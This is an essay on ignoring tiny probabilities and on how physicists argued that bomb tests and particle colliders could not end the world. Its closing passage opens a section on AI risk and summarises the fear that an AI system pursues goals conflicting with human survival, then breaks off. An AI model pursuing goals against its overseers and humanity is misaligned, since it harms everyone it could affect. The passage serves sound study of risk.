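Nicolaus Bernoulli, Daniel's cousin, had suggested ignoring very small probabilities before Buffon did. He was thinking about the St. Petersburg game, in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads and the prize doubles with every toss. In Buffon's version, the prize starts at 1 écu for heads on the first toss. Each possible length of the game adds half an écu to the expected value, so the total is infinite, though few people would pay much to play.

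If we ignore chances below 1 in 10,000, only the first 13 tosses count, and the game is worth 6.5 écus. Buffon had a child play it 2,048 times, and the average prize was 4.91 écus. The two figures are close partly by luck, because more games would tend to produce a higher average.

The philosopher Nicholas Smith revived the idea in 2014. He argued that rationality cannot require unlimited precision, so in any decision there is some probability below which a person may ignore an outcome. Bradley Monton went further in 2019 and argued that people should ignore such outcomes. He pointed out that someone who always maximises expected utility could take one long shot after another and end up needlessly poor and close to death. A good average over many lives does not help a person who has only one. Monton lets people choose their own threshold, within reason. The treatise on annuities had likewise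 conceded that it may be useful for a man to know which risks his temperament lets him disregard.

Smith's argument is convincing when an imprecise answer does little harm, but a difference of 10⁻³⁰ in probability matters if the stakes are 10⁴⁰. Monton's argument is strongest for gambles with one's own life. Peirce faced the same problem in his example of a man choosing between two packs of cards. He said the man should identify with an unlimited community, and across a large community improbable gambles sometimes succeed.

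### Twenty leaks

Suppose a chemical plant has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a deadly gas leak this year. A manager who ignores any probability below 1 in 10,000 has to take this seriously. But the gas can escape through any of twenty valves, and each has a 1 in 20,000 chance of being the one that fails. If the manager lists twenty possible leaks instead of one, each falls below her threshold and she ignores the whole danger, although nothing about the plant has changed.

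A rule that ignores any outcome below some probability threshold faces the partition problem, because people can divide any event into smaller, less probable ones. *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2020) gives the example of a person who will live for some random length of time between zero and one year. Every exact length has a probability of zero, so the rule tells us to ignore all of them. A simple version of the rule, which the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* calls "naive discounting", assumes that no outcome below the threshold will happen and considers only the rest. If the threshold were above 1 in 20,000, this version would rule out every outcome of a raffle with 20,000 tickets and a different prize for each.

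Beckstead and Thomas propose a repair they call tail discounting. For each outcome, the manager asks how likely it is that things will turn out at least that badly, rather than how likely that outcome is by itself. All twenty leaks are equally deadly, so she has to count them together, and their combined probability of 1 in 1,000 is above her threshold. She ignores only the very worst outcomes and the very best, and each group only if its combined probability is below the threshold.

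Tail discounting solves the partition problem, but probabilities close to the threshold remain a difficulty. It ranks a chance of saving 10⁸⁰ lives that is just below the threshold no higher than a chance of saving one life that is just above it, however close the two probabilities are.

Thresholds can also make people indifferent when they shouldn't be. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, imagine a committee choosing paint for a playground. Two paints are identical except that one contains a chemical that can cause cancer in children with a very rare condition. If the risk is below the threshold, a committee that ignores it completely has no reason to prefer the safe paint. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, adds that people who exclude improbable events stop caring how improbable or how bad those events are. Tail discounting lets the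 ignored outcomes break ties, so the committee would choose the safe paint if the two cost the same, but would buy the other if the safe paint cost a cent more.

### Small risks that add up

Lundgren and Stefánsson summarise several ways of setting a threshold that the philosopher Martin Peterson examined in 2002. A fixed number is arbitrary, since nobody can explain why we should ignore a risk of 1 in a million but not one of 1.00001 in a million. Using a risk's natural level as the threshold fails because natural hazards such as radon can be dangerous.

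Another proposal is to ignore harm that scientists could never detect. Hansson had already answered this with the example of substances that each raise a person's chance of death by half a percentage point. Doctors can tell who died from the substance if the chance was almost zero before, but if it was already 10%, they can't distinguish the extra deaths from the others, even though the substance is just as deadly. Peterson concluded that the threshold for ignoring a risk is real but vague. He thought that people may argue about one in a million, but that nobody doubts a lifetime risk of 10⁻¹² is negligible.

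Lundgren and Stefánsson reply that whether a probability is small enough to ignore depends on how many people face the risk. In a population of 10²⁰, a lifetime risk of 10⁻¹² would kill about 100 million people. If the threshold depends on the population, somebody has to decide which population to count.

Suppose that a new chemical gives each of a country's 100 million people a 1 in 20 million chance of dying. In a town of 1,000 people, the chance of any death is 1 in 20,000, so under Buffon's rule each of the country's 100,000 mayors can ignore the chemical. Yet the country should expect about five deaths, and the chance of at least one is over 99%. Lundgren and Stefánsson conclude that the decision has to cover the whole population, including future people and the other chemicals they will be exposed to. But nobody can work that out, so the threshold no longer saves any effort, which was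 its main attraction.

That seems too pessimistic about regulators, who can budget for total risk. If they will tolerate a total risk of 1 in 10,000 per person and expect to approve about 100 chemicals, they can allow each chemical a risk of 1 in a million. Their estimate of the number of chemicals is rough, but they can revise it. The risk researchers Terje Aven and Seif also defended the principle as useful in practice, and Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022) replied to them in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* But a risk budget depends on how much harm is tolerable and how many risks there are, so it is not a threshold that applies whatever the stakes.

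### The devil's tickets

Even if a threshold survived all these objections, we would still need to know what to do as a probability gradually shrinks toward it. Beckstead and Thomas illustrate this with a story. You are on your deathbed, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you ten years but has only a 99.9% chance of working. That seems a good deal, so you accept. He then repeats the offer again and again, each time multiplying the years by 10 and the chance by 0.999.

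| Swaps | Years of happy life | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Certain |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 10 | 10 billion | 99.0% |
| 1,000 | 1 followed by 1,000 zeros | 37% |
| 9,205 | 1 followed by 9,205 zeros | 1 in 9,993 |
| 50,000 | 1 followed by 50,000 zeros | About 1 in 5 × 10²¹ |

Every swap looks as good as the one before, but someone who accepts all 50,000 will almost certainly die at once. Beckstead and Thomas show that any theory of how to rank such gambles must have one of three unattractive features:

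- **Recklessness:** It prefers an arbitrarily small chance of some huge finite prize to any modest good for certain. This is what others call fanaticism.
- **Timidity:** At some point it refuses to let the chance fall even slightly, however much larger the prize becomes.
- **Non-transitive preferences:** It ranks each ticket above the previous one but does not rank the last above the first. Someone with such preferences might pay to swap the last ticket for the first and then start again.

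Ignoring probabilities below some threshold is a form of timidity, and it stops you only after a great many swaps. With a threshold of 1 in 10,000, you would accept 9,205 swaps, leaving you with a 99.99% chance of immediate death. You would then refuse the next swap, although it is as good as any of the others.

A more natural way to be timid is to put a limit on how valuable a prize can be. Ten billion happy years might be so close to the limit that more years would add almost nothing. But suppose a coin toss gives you ten billion happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. Someone offers to raise the happy years to 10⁸⁰ if you accept two hours of misery on tails. With a limit on value, you may have to refuse because of the extra hour.

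The corresponding idea for disasters is a limit on how bad things can get. Beckstead and Thomas find this even harder to accept. It implies that once trillions of people are suffering, the suffering of trillions more hardly matters.

Recklessness has its own problems. A reckless person would value some versions of the St. Petersburg game above every prize the game could give, so she would trade whatever she won for another turn. She would also prefer any chance of an infinite reward to any finite good, and only proof that the reward was impossible would change her mind. Beckstead and Thomas do not say which of the three features we should accept.

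### Luck on a distant planet

*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) argues that we should accept fanaticism because avoiding it is worse, since anyone who rejects it must let their choices depend on remote events they cannot affect, such as what happened in ancient Egypt. *Tiny probabilities of great value* gives a similar argument that we can check with small numbers.

Suppose that a safe option creates one happy life for certain, while a risky option has a 24% chance of creating five and otherwise creates none. Far away, on a planet we can't affect, the number of happy lives depends on luck. There is a 24% chance of none and a 19% chance each of one, two, three or four. Suppose also that the risky option succeeds exactly when the planet has none. The totals for the two places are then:

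| Happy lives in total | With the safe option | With the risky option |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 19% |
| 2 | 19% | 19% |
| 3 | 19% | 19% |
| 4 | 19% | 19% |
| 5 | 19% | 24% |

The risky option differs only in moving five percentage points of probability from one happy life to five, so its totals are clearly better. If the distant planet should not affect our choice, the risky option must also be better without it. The same argument works for a one-in-a-billion chance if the prize and the range of luck on the planet are large enough, and it then leads to fanaticism.

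The principle that the distant planet makes no difference leads to a contradiction in games with infinitely many possible outcomes. Suppose two planets each play a St. Petersburg game for 2, 4, 8 or more happy lives, and the same coin decides both results. Each game is then replaced with a worse one that pays 1, 3, 7 and so on with the same probabilities. If other planets make no difference, the change must be for the worse, since each planet's game is worse by itself. But the essay shows that the two worse games can be linked so that the planets' combined total is exactly what it was before. The argument for fanaticism uses only finite games, so this contradiction does not refute it, but it does give a reason to doubt one of its premises.

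Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, argues that opponents of fanaticism need not worry about the arguments against them, because some work only against implausible versions of their view and others create problems for fanatics too. Barrett compares ordinary judgments about risk with classical mechanics, which works well at moderate sizes and speeds but breaks down at the extremes.

Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, holds that rational people may differ in their attitudes to extreme risks, but that rationality rules out the most sweeping forms of both fanaticism and its opposite. He argues that in practice even a minimal principle of rationality will very often require people to follow expected value, and so to give some small probabilities a lot of weight. The table suggests how this could happen. If we care about the total and are that uncertain about the rest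 of the world, the risky option gives us better odds overall, without our having to assume that the distant planet is irrelevant.

### When a threshold does no harm

According to a forum summary of her working paper on tiny probabilities and the far future, the philosopher Petra Kosonen argues that longtermism holds even if we ignore small probabilities to protect ourselves from the mugger. The estimates of extinction risk that longtermists usually cite are far above any threshold that Buffon or Borel proposed. One donor's chance of preventing extinction may well be below those thresholds, but if all donors ignored extinction risk for that reason, they would make the same mistake as the 100,000 mayors.

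Ignoring probabilities below some threshold does no harm if the stakes have a limit. The physicist Appleby, in *Facts, Values and Quanta*, puts the chance that a ten-kilometre asteroid will hit the Earth in the next 50 years at about one in a million. The U.S. government pays to track asteroids, so it evidently does not treat this chance as zero. But nobody would insure against an event with a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰. Appleby suggests that such judgments reflect the scale of human affairs, including a world economy that he put at about 10¹⁶ U.S. cents a year. If the smallest possible payment is one cent and the largest possible loss is a year of the world's output, no precaution can break even against an event with a probability below 10⁻¹⁶, so people could safely ignore such events.

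The larger the possible loss, the lower the threshold for ignoring it has to be. In *Don't Worry*, Sandberg tries out a threshold of one in 10 billion for the destruction of the world, since the expected number of deaths would then be less than one. If we also count 10⁴⁶ possible future lives, he notes, the threshold falls to 10⁻⁴⁶. Some risks are below even that, such as everyone alive dying of natural causes within a year, which he gives a probability of about 1 in a number with 720 billion zeros. We can ignore that risk at any stakes people normally discuss, but this is because we have compared its probability with the stakes.

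### A tiny number or no number

Sandberg's figure for everyone dying within a year presumably comes from ordinary death rates, just as Buffon's came from mortality tables. A calculated figure can be wrong, but we can compare it with a threshold, whereas the pooh-pooh argument gives us no number to compare. Sandberg writes that rational people may ignore some uncertain risks, but only if they have good reasons to think the risks are unlikely enough, because "uncertainty alone does not help".

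Buffon sometimes confused the two cases. He claimed that if something with an unknown but constant cause happens 14 times in a row, the odds are 16,384 to 1 that it will happen again, so we may be certain of it. That number is 2¹⁴, which gives the odds against a fair coin landing heads 14 times in a row, not the odds that an unexplained run will continue. Laplace's rule would put the chance of an exception next time at 1 in 16. Lowering the 95% upper bound on that chance to Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials without an exception.

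The philosopher Martin Smith has proposed a test that doesn't depend on a numerical threshold. We may ignore an event if it would be abnormal enough, meaning roughly that it would call for a great deal of explanation. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023), in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?*, reject this proposal, mainly because it still relies on ignoring some risks altogether. Smith's test would also have allowed the Paris academicians to ignore the possibility of stones falling from the sky, since such an event would have called for a great deal of explanation in 1790.

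A probability threshold can justify ignoring the chance that a ticket will win a large, fair lottery, but it could not have justified ignoring the risk from the refrigerants used in 1950, because nobody had estimated how likely they were to do harm.

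## What does it take to rule out a catastrophe by argument?

Nobody in 1950 suspected that refrigerants were dangerous, but physicists have several times suspected that an experiment might destroy the world. They worked out what the disaster would require and looked for a reason it could not happen, rather than relying on the lack of any sign of danger.

### Setting fire to the air

In 1942 Edward Teller, one of the physicists planning the atomic bomb, worried that its heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse together. The energy released would heat the surrounding air, and the reaction might spread around the planet. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) reports that his colleague Hans Bethe estimated the probability as very low. But nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse when the first bomb test, Trinity, went ahead in July 1945.

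A year later Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the case for safety in a classified Los Alamos report numbered LA-602. They reasoned that a nuclear fire can spread only if the burning air gains energy faster than it loses it, so they compared the two rates:

1. **Gains.** Nitrogen nuclei repel each other, and only some collisions bring them close enough to react. The physicists did not know how many, so they chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger. In one version, any two nuclei that came within touching distance reacted, however slowly they were moving.
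2. **Losses.** The hot nuclei pass some of their energy to electrons, which give off X-rays. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so the energy escapes.
3. **Comparison.** The physicists divided the losses by the gains and called the result the "safety factor". It stayed above one at every temperature they considered, which meant that the fire would go out.

In *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Yiu (2020) writes that at 11 billion kelvins the energy gained would be a thousandth of the energy lost. A real bomb briefly reaches tens of millions of kelvins. The safety factor shrank at higher temperatures, so the physicists also considered how much air a bomb would have to heat. The hot region would have to be more than 100 metres across to keep the energy from leaking away. Heating that much air to the most worrying temperature would take the complete fission of over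 a thousand tonnes of bomb material, while the Trinity bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium.

Harrington's reassurance in 1940 rested on a few experiments that had fizzled out. LA-602 is a much better argument because it covers conditions that nobody had tried, and because its assumptions about nitrogen could be badly wrong without making its conclusion about the air wrong. In the early 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge in Tennessee measured the reaction with a new accelerator and found that nitrogen fuses less readily than Teller and his colleagues had assumed. Alexander Zucker, one of the experimenters, later recalled that nobody had told them directly why anyone wanted the data.

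LA-602 ends by mentioning the remote possibility that the air might burn in some more complicated way, and it calls for further work because its argument is complex and has little experimental support. Wiescher and Langanke point out that neutrons from a bomb also turn nitrogen into radioactive carbon-14, a reaction that the report does not consider. This reaction could not set fire to the air, but by the 1960s bomb tests had doubled the proportion of carbon-14 in the atmosphere.

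### Three chances in a million

Rudner wondered how certain the bomb's designers had wanted to be. In 1959, the novelist Pearl Buck published one answer in an interview with Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project. She reported that Compton would have stopped the work if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower.

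Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, could not see how any meaningful calculation had produced such a figure. LA-602 contains no probability of disaster and no basis for deriving one. After a professor repeated the figure in 1975, Bethe replied that igniting the atmosphere "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". When Kent contacted him in 2000, Bethe suggested that Compton had made up the number "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large.

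Compton apparently never corrected Buck's account, so he may well have thought that three in a million was about the highest risk the project could accept. Some 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so that risk amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths. That is a strikingly large number to accept for a test, even in wartime, though Compton may have weighed it against the deaths he expected if Germany got the bomb first.

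### Strangelets at Brookhaven

The next well-known scare involved the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a machine at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island that collides gold nuclei at close to the speed of light. In July 1999, before it started running, Scientific American printed a letter asking whether it might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that this was not credible, but he raised another possibility, a strangelet disaster, which he called "not plausible". Johnson (2009) recounts in *The Black Hole Case* that journalists kept asking whether the machine was safe.

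Ordinary nuclei consist of two kinds of quark, called up and down. Strange matter, which nobody has ever observed, would contain a third kind as well, and a strangelet would be a small lump of it. Adrian Kent, who had also questioned Tegmark and Bostrom's use of the Earth's formation date, listed what would have to be true for a strangelet to destroy the Earth:

1. Strange matter is stable.
2. Strangelets with a negative charge can last long enough to do harm.
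3. Collisions between gold nuclei can produce them.
4. A strangelet can survive being slowed down by the matter around it.
5. It then absorbs one nucleus after another until it has consumed the planet.

The charge matters because a positively charged strangelet would repel nuclei instead of absorbing them. Physicists had theoretical reasons to doubt the first three conditions. For instance, more than a third of the quarks in a negative strangelet would have to be strange quarks, which is unlikely because strange quarks are heavier than the other two kinds.

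Brookhaven's director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the possible disasters. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) notes that they finished by the end of September 1999. Their report, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, concluded that theory "firmly excluded" a strangelet catastrophe and that there was no reason to delay. But theories about strange matter are uncertain, so the physicists also looked for evidence that depended less on theory.

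### What the Moon can tell us

Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, and some of them are heavy nuclei. They have been striking the Moon for about 4.5 billion years. The Moon has no atmosphere to stop them, and its surface is about 4% iron, so heavy nuclei have been colliding there at high energies all that time. If such collisions easily produced dangerous strangelets, the Moon would have turned into strange matter long ago.

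To estimate the risk from this, the panel compared the Moon's collisions with the 200 billion or so planned for RHIC's ten-year life. Suppose the Moon has had 100,000 times as many, after allowing for the differences between the two sets of collisions. If RHIC had a 1 in 100,000 chance of making a dangerous strangelet, the Moon's collisions should have made about one by now. If RHIC's chance were much higher, the Moon would almost certainly be gone. So the chance is probably no higher than about 1 in 100,000.

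An especially awkward difference between the two kinds of collision is the speed of what they produce. A cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus, so anything the collision produces flies off at high speed and may break up as it moves through the Moon. RHIC's beams meet head-on, so a strangelet could emerge almost at rest and survive.

Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz, working with CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, tried to avoid this problem by considering cosmic rays that collide with one another in space. Some strangelets from these collisions would move slowly enough to survive. They would drift into clouds of gas that form stars, and the stars would explode. Astronomers see too few exploding stars for this to happen often.

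The table gives the resulting limits on the chance of disaster over RHIC's ten years. It also gives the expected number of deaths, assuming a chance equal to the limit and a world population of six billion. "Gold" here includes other nuclei of similar weight.

| Evidence and main assumption | Highest chance left open | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Moon: iron hitting iron is a good model, at a lower energy than RHIC's | 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 |
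| Stars: slow strangelets survive in space | 2 in 100 million | 120 |
| Moon: only gold hitting iron counts, at the lower energy | 2 in a million | 12,000 |
| Moon: iron hitting iron is a good model, at RHIC's energy | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Moon: only gold hitting gold counts | No useful limit | Unknown |

The panel included the lower energy because its members thought strangelets were slightly more likely to form at that energy. The collisions in the last row are the most like RHIC's own, but they are too rare on the Moon to be informative.

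### A comfortable margin of error

In the first version of the panel's report, the limits from the Moon were ten times weaker. One put the chance of catastrophe at no more than 1 in 10,000, which the panel said still left "a comfortable margin of error". Kent objected that nobody in their right mind would try to reassure the public with a 1 in 10,000 limit on the chance of destroying the Earth. At that limit, the expected number of deaths would be 600,000.

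He later suggested how four capable physicists might have made this mistake. If a disaster at RHIC were almost certain, the Moon should have produced about 10,000 dangerous strangelets by now, and its chance of surviving would be e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is practically zero. The Moon's survival is therefore overwhelming evidence against a near-certain disaster, which sounds very reassuring. But it is very little evidence against a 1 in 10,000 risk, because the expected number of strangelets would then be only one, and the Moon's chance of surviving would be e⁻¹, or about 37%. To exclude a risk with 95% confidence, as in the 3/*n* rule, the expected number has to be three, so by that standard every limit from the Moon should be about three times higher.

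Dar and his colleagues made a similar slip when they wrote that their result made it safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. Their upper limit on the risk, 2 in 100 million per decade, allows for one expected disaster over that time. If the risk were that high, the machine would probably destroy the Earth before the 500 million years were up.

De Rújula, who led a panel at CERN, called it "absurd" to multiply the limit by the world's population. Kent replied that RHIC would never have been approved if it were certain to kill 120 people, and that a gamble with the same expected number of deaths is at least as bad. The break-even probability rests on the same reasoning, which does not seem absurd. But the table gives upper limits, not estimates, and Kent stressed that all the evidence is compatible with a risk of exactly zero. The figure of 120 deaths is therefore not a forecast. It shows how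 much harm the evidence from the stars leaves possible, which is a reason to want a better argument.

A limit on the acceptable risk of catastrophe can be estimated from British guidelines for nuclear waste disposal, which did not accept an annual risk above one in a million of an accident that would typically kill a handful of people. Scaled up to an accident that would kill everyone alive, this gives a limit of about 10⁻¹⁵ a year. If we also count the 10¹⁷ people who might live over the next billion years, the limit falls to 10⁻²² a year. Some people at Brookhaven and CERN had discussed a laxer standard, under which an experiment is acceptable if it is less likely to end humanity than an asteroid is, a risk of about one in a billion a year. Kent had little sympathy with this standard, because the fact that everyone dies of something would not excuse a factory that killed 10,000 people a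 year.

He admitted that the benefits of an experiment might justify a higher risk, since basic research sometimes saves lives in ways nobody foresaw. Even so, counting collisions on the Moon cannot show that the risk is anywhere near as low as 10⁻¹⁵. If the standard should be that strict, most of the reassurance has to come from theory.

### A one per cent hypothesis

Every limit in the table depends on assumptions, and Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, looked for ways those assumptions might fail. Gold might produce strangelets where iron does not. Strangelets might last for more than a millionth of a second but less than a million years. That would be long enough to destroy the Earth from inside a laboratory but not long enough to reach a newly forming star. Kent did not think these possibilities likely, but he argued that anyone who claims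 a limit of one in a million has to be at least that confident in the assumptions behind it.

Scientists are not used to working this way. In everyday research, he observed, they often drop a hypothesis that has at best a 1% chance of being right, and hardly anyone takes seriously a scenario that needs two or three such hypotheses. They have to do this, because science would otherwise move very slowly. But three independent hypotheses with a 1% chance each have a one in a million chance of all being right, which is too high to ignore when the Earth is at stake. The habit is a professional version of the default, and it does little harm in everyday research because another scientist can revive a good idea that was dropped.

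After his criticisms, the panel revised its report. It removed the reassuring remarks about its limits, accepted that unlucky assumptions could invalidate those limits, and declined to decide what risk would be acceptable. It now relied mainly on theory. This was a reasonable response, but the revised argument was no longer the one Brookhaven had presented to the public, and in April 2003 the laboratory's website was still directing readers to the original version.

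### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this worry into a formula. Let *X* mean that the catastrophe happens and *A* that the safety argument is sound. Then:

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

The vertical bar means "given that". An expert report supplies only P(*X* | *A*), the chance of disaster given that the report is right. To estimate P(*X*), the overall chance of disaster, a reader also has to consider that the report may be wrong.

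Suppose a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. Its argument looks solid, so we give it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw. Even if it is flawed, we put the chance of disaster at only 1 in 1,000.

- If the argument is sound, it contributes 0.999 × 10⁻⁹, or about one in a billion.
- If it is flawed, it contributes 10⁻³ × 10⁻³, or one in a million.

The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the figure in the report. Almost all of the risk comes from the possibility that the experts made a mistake, so calculating the one in a billion more precisely would barely change the total.

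The same applies when experts call a disaster impossible, as Bethe did. The first term is then zero, but the second may not be. The correction hardly matters for ordinary risks. A 10% chance of rain, for example, stays close to 10%.

An error could also mean that the true risk is lower than the report claims. Ord and colleagues reply that when the estimate is one in a billion, the true risk can be only slightly lower but could be much higher. If an expert had claimed that disaster was 99.9999999% certain, allowing for error would lower the figure.

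### How often do experts make mistakes?

Ord and colleagues think that a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is a generous estimate, even for a team of distinguished physicists. Journals had retracted only about 6 in every 100,000 biomedical papers in one large database, but most journals get much less scrutiny than the leading ones. Researchers estimated that if all journals got as much scrutiny as those, the retraction rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. About 62% of retractions between 1982 and 2002 were for honest mistakes, and many flawed papers are never retracted.

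Other error rates are even higher. Hospital staff give the wrong dose of a drug about 1–2% of the time, although they know that a patient's life may depend on it. In a sample of papers from Nature and the British Medical Journal, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying. Audits of working spreadsheets found mistakes in around 88% of them.

These figures are old, and none of them measures how often a physicist's safety argument reaches the wrong conclusion. Most rounding errors change nothing important. The Los Alamos physicists were wrong about how readily nitrogen fuses, but their error was on the safe side. Physicists reviewing a possible end of the world are also likely to check their work more carefully than someone filling in a spreadsheet. The figures make an error rate of one in a billion look absurd, but we can't tell from them whether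 the right rate is 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000.

The longer an argument is, the more likely it is to contain an unnoticed mistake. The argument in the paper by Dar and his colleagues has about 30 steps. If each had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%. RHIC had been running for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that its safety case ignored selection effects. Their correction left the estimated risk below one in a trillion a year, but until they made it, nobody knew the flaw was harmless.

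Ord and colleagues sort mistakes by where they occur, because different mistakes need different checks:

- **The calculation.** In 1999 NASA lost a spacecraft at Mars because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones. A second person who repeats the sum can often catch such an error.
- **The model.** In 1954 designers at Los Alamos expected a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had neglected a reaction involving lithium-7. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Repeating their sums would not have helped, since the sums left out the reaction.
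- **The theory.** In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old. He did not know about radioactivity, and neither did anyone who might have checked his work.

Comparing Castle Bravo with LA-602 is uncomfortable because the same laboratory produced both, eight years apart, and both required physicists to list the reactions that mattered. But LA-602 left a wide margin for error, whereas the bomb's designers were trying to predict the yield accurately.

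### Three arguments at CERN

In 2008 CERN was preparing to start the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which would collide protons at higher energies than any earlier machine. This time people mostly feared microscopic black holes, which the LHC might create according to some speculative theories with extra dimensions of space. Physicists expected these to evaporate at once, as Stephen Hawking had predicted. But in 2001 two physicists had suggested using such black holes to test Hawking's theory, and critics asked how anyone could rely on a theory that still needed testing.

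The obvious answer was that cosmic rays had been producing similar collisions for billions of years. This has the same weakness as the Moon argument, because a black hole made by a cosmic ray might fly straight through the Earth, while one made at the LHC might stay. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano therefore built a case in three parts, which Ord and colleagues describe:

1. Several different theories, and not just Hawking's, imply that microscopic black holes evaporate quickly.
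2. Suppose they don't evaporate. Those made by cosmic rays could still pass harmlessly through the Earth only if they quickly lost their electric charge, because a charged one would slow down and stop inside it. As far as physicists know, black holes that cannot evaporate cannot shed their charge either.
3. Suppose they are both stable and neutral. If the extra dimensions are smaller than about 20 nanometres, a black hole would take longer to consume the Earth than the planet has left. If they are larger, it would grow quickly, but it would do the same inside white dwarfs and neutron stars. These are dense enough to stop even a fast black hole, and astronomers see many that are far older than they could be if this were happening.

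Each part matters only if the ones before it fail. Suppose each has a 1 in 100 chance of being wrong. If the three parts are independent, the chance that all of them fail is 1 in a million, which is lower than any single argument of this kind could plausibly achieve. But arguments about the same object are rarely independent. If a failure of the first part raised the chance that each of the others was wrong to 1 in 5, the chance that all three fail would be 1 in 2,500.

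The third part helps most because it uses a different kind of evidence. A mistake about how black holes evaporate would not change the ages of white dwarfs. The third part is still not fully independent of the others, since astronomers need a theory of how black holes grow to interpret those ages. Kent had made the same point about RHIC, where someone with a mistaken theory of strangelets might also misread the evidence from the Moon.

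Ord and colleagues also recommend a method that he had used informally. One team argues for safety, another looks for ways disaster could happen, and the two criticise each other's work in several rounds. This is meant to counter the 1% habit, because the second team's job is to pursue ideas that a busy researcher would drop.

### Can the formula inflate any fear?

The weakest part of the formula is P(*X* | not *A*), the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues concede that for the LHC we have very little idea what it should be. Someone afraid of demons could set it at 10%, multiply that by a 1 in 1,000 chance that the sceptics have made a mistake, and conclude that demons have a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending the world, which no argument would reduce to zero.

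The best reply is that if an argument turns out to be worthless, we should go back to what we thought before we heard it, so we are not free to choose any figure we like. The online essay *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* gives the example of an election forecast in which a computer model makes one candidate a billion-to-one favourite. If the program has a bug, we are back to roughly even odds. But if we have misunderstood the rules of a lottery with a billion tickets, we still have no reason to think any given ticket is more likely to win than the others, so its chance stays at one in a billion.

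Let *q* be the probability we gave the disaster before hearing the safety argument. If a sound argument would leave almost no risk, the formula becomes roughly:

P(*X*) ≈ *q* × P(not *A*)

Since P(not *A*) cannot be more than 1, the result cannot be higher than *q*. Used this way, the formula never increases a fear, and only limits how much an argument can reduce it. If we are 99% sure that an argument is sound, it can reduce the risk by a factor of 100, but not 10²⁰. The man who fears demons gets an alarming result because he started with 10%, so we should dispute that number.

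This also answers the complaint that the formula would forbid us to drop a pencil because nobody can prove beyond all doubt that doing so won't destroy the world. Nobody has suggested how dropping a pencil could destroy the world, and Ord and colleagues note that not dropping it seems just as likely to do so. By Hansson's test, the two possibilities cancel out.

We can safely go back to *q* if an argument fails because of a slip in arithmetic. But if it fails because physicists have misunderstood quarks, our original *q* may have depended on the same misunderstanding, and the true risk could be higher. We should therefore choose *q* without relying on the theory that might be wrong, which is often difficult.

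For strangelets, *q* depends on the five conditions. Someone who gives each a 1 in 10 chance, assuming the ones before it hold, gets a *q* of 1 in 100,000. Multiplying that by a 1 in 1,000 chance that the safety argument is flawed gives a 1 in 100 million chance of catastrophe, or about 60 expected deaths. With the same chance of a flaw, someone who gives each condition a 1 in 100 chance gets 1 in 10 trillion, or well under one expected death. Changing each of the five guesses by a factor of 10 changes the answer by a factor of 100,000, so neither result should count as a measurement.

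Ord and colleagues make better use of the formula by working backwards. Suppose people would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC. With 6.5 billion people alive, the chance that it kills everyone must be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must then be below 0.15%. They think it too bold to assume this without a substantive argument, and conclude that CERN's safety report should not settle the question.

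That seems a little harsh on CERN. Even if one part of Giddings and Mangano's case is flawed, the others might still hold, and a disaster would also require the LHC to produce black holes. Someone could reasonably argue on those grounds that the chance of disaster given a flaw is below 0.15%. But 1,000 deaths is a generous allowance. If people would accept only one, that chance would have to be below about 1.5 in a million, which would be much harder to defend.

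The formula also applies to the argument behind it. Suppose there is a 90% chance that this argument is wrong and that we should take safety reports at face value. In the earlier example, the 10% chance that it is right still gives a risk of about 1 in 10 million, 100 times the reported figure.

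## Can catastrophe from AI be dismissed for want of evidence?

Physicists could rule out a burning atmosphere because they understood how hot air loses energy. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI systems far more capable than today's would behave, so people who argue about the danger rely much more on what has or has not happened so far.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, describe two main fears. One is that people will use AI, by accident or on purpose, to cause something like a man-made plague. The other, which gets more attention from researchers, is that an AI system will pursue goals that conflict with human survival. The argument for this has roughly four steps:

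1. It is hard to specify exactly what we want a system to do. King Midas asked that everything he touched should turn to gold, and then he could not eat.
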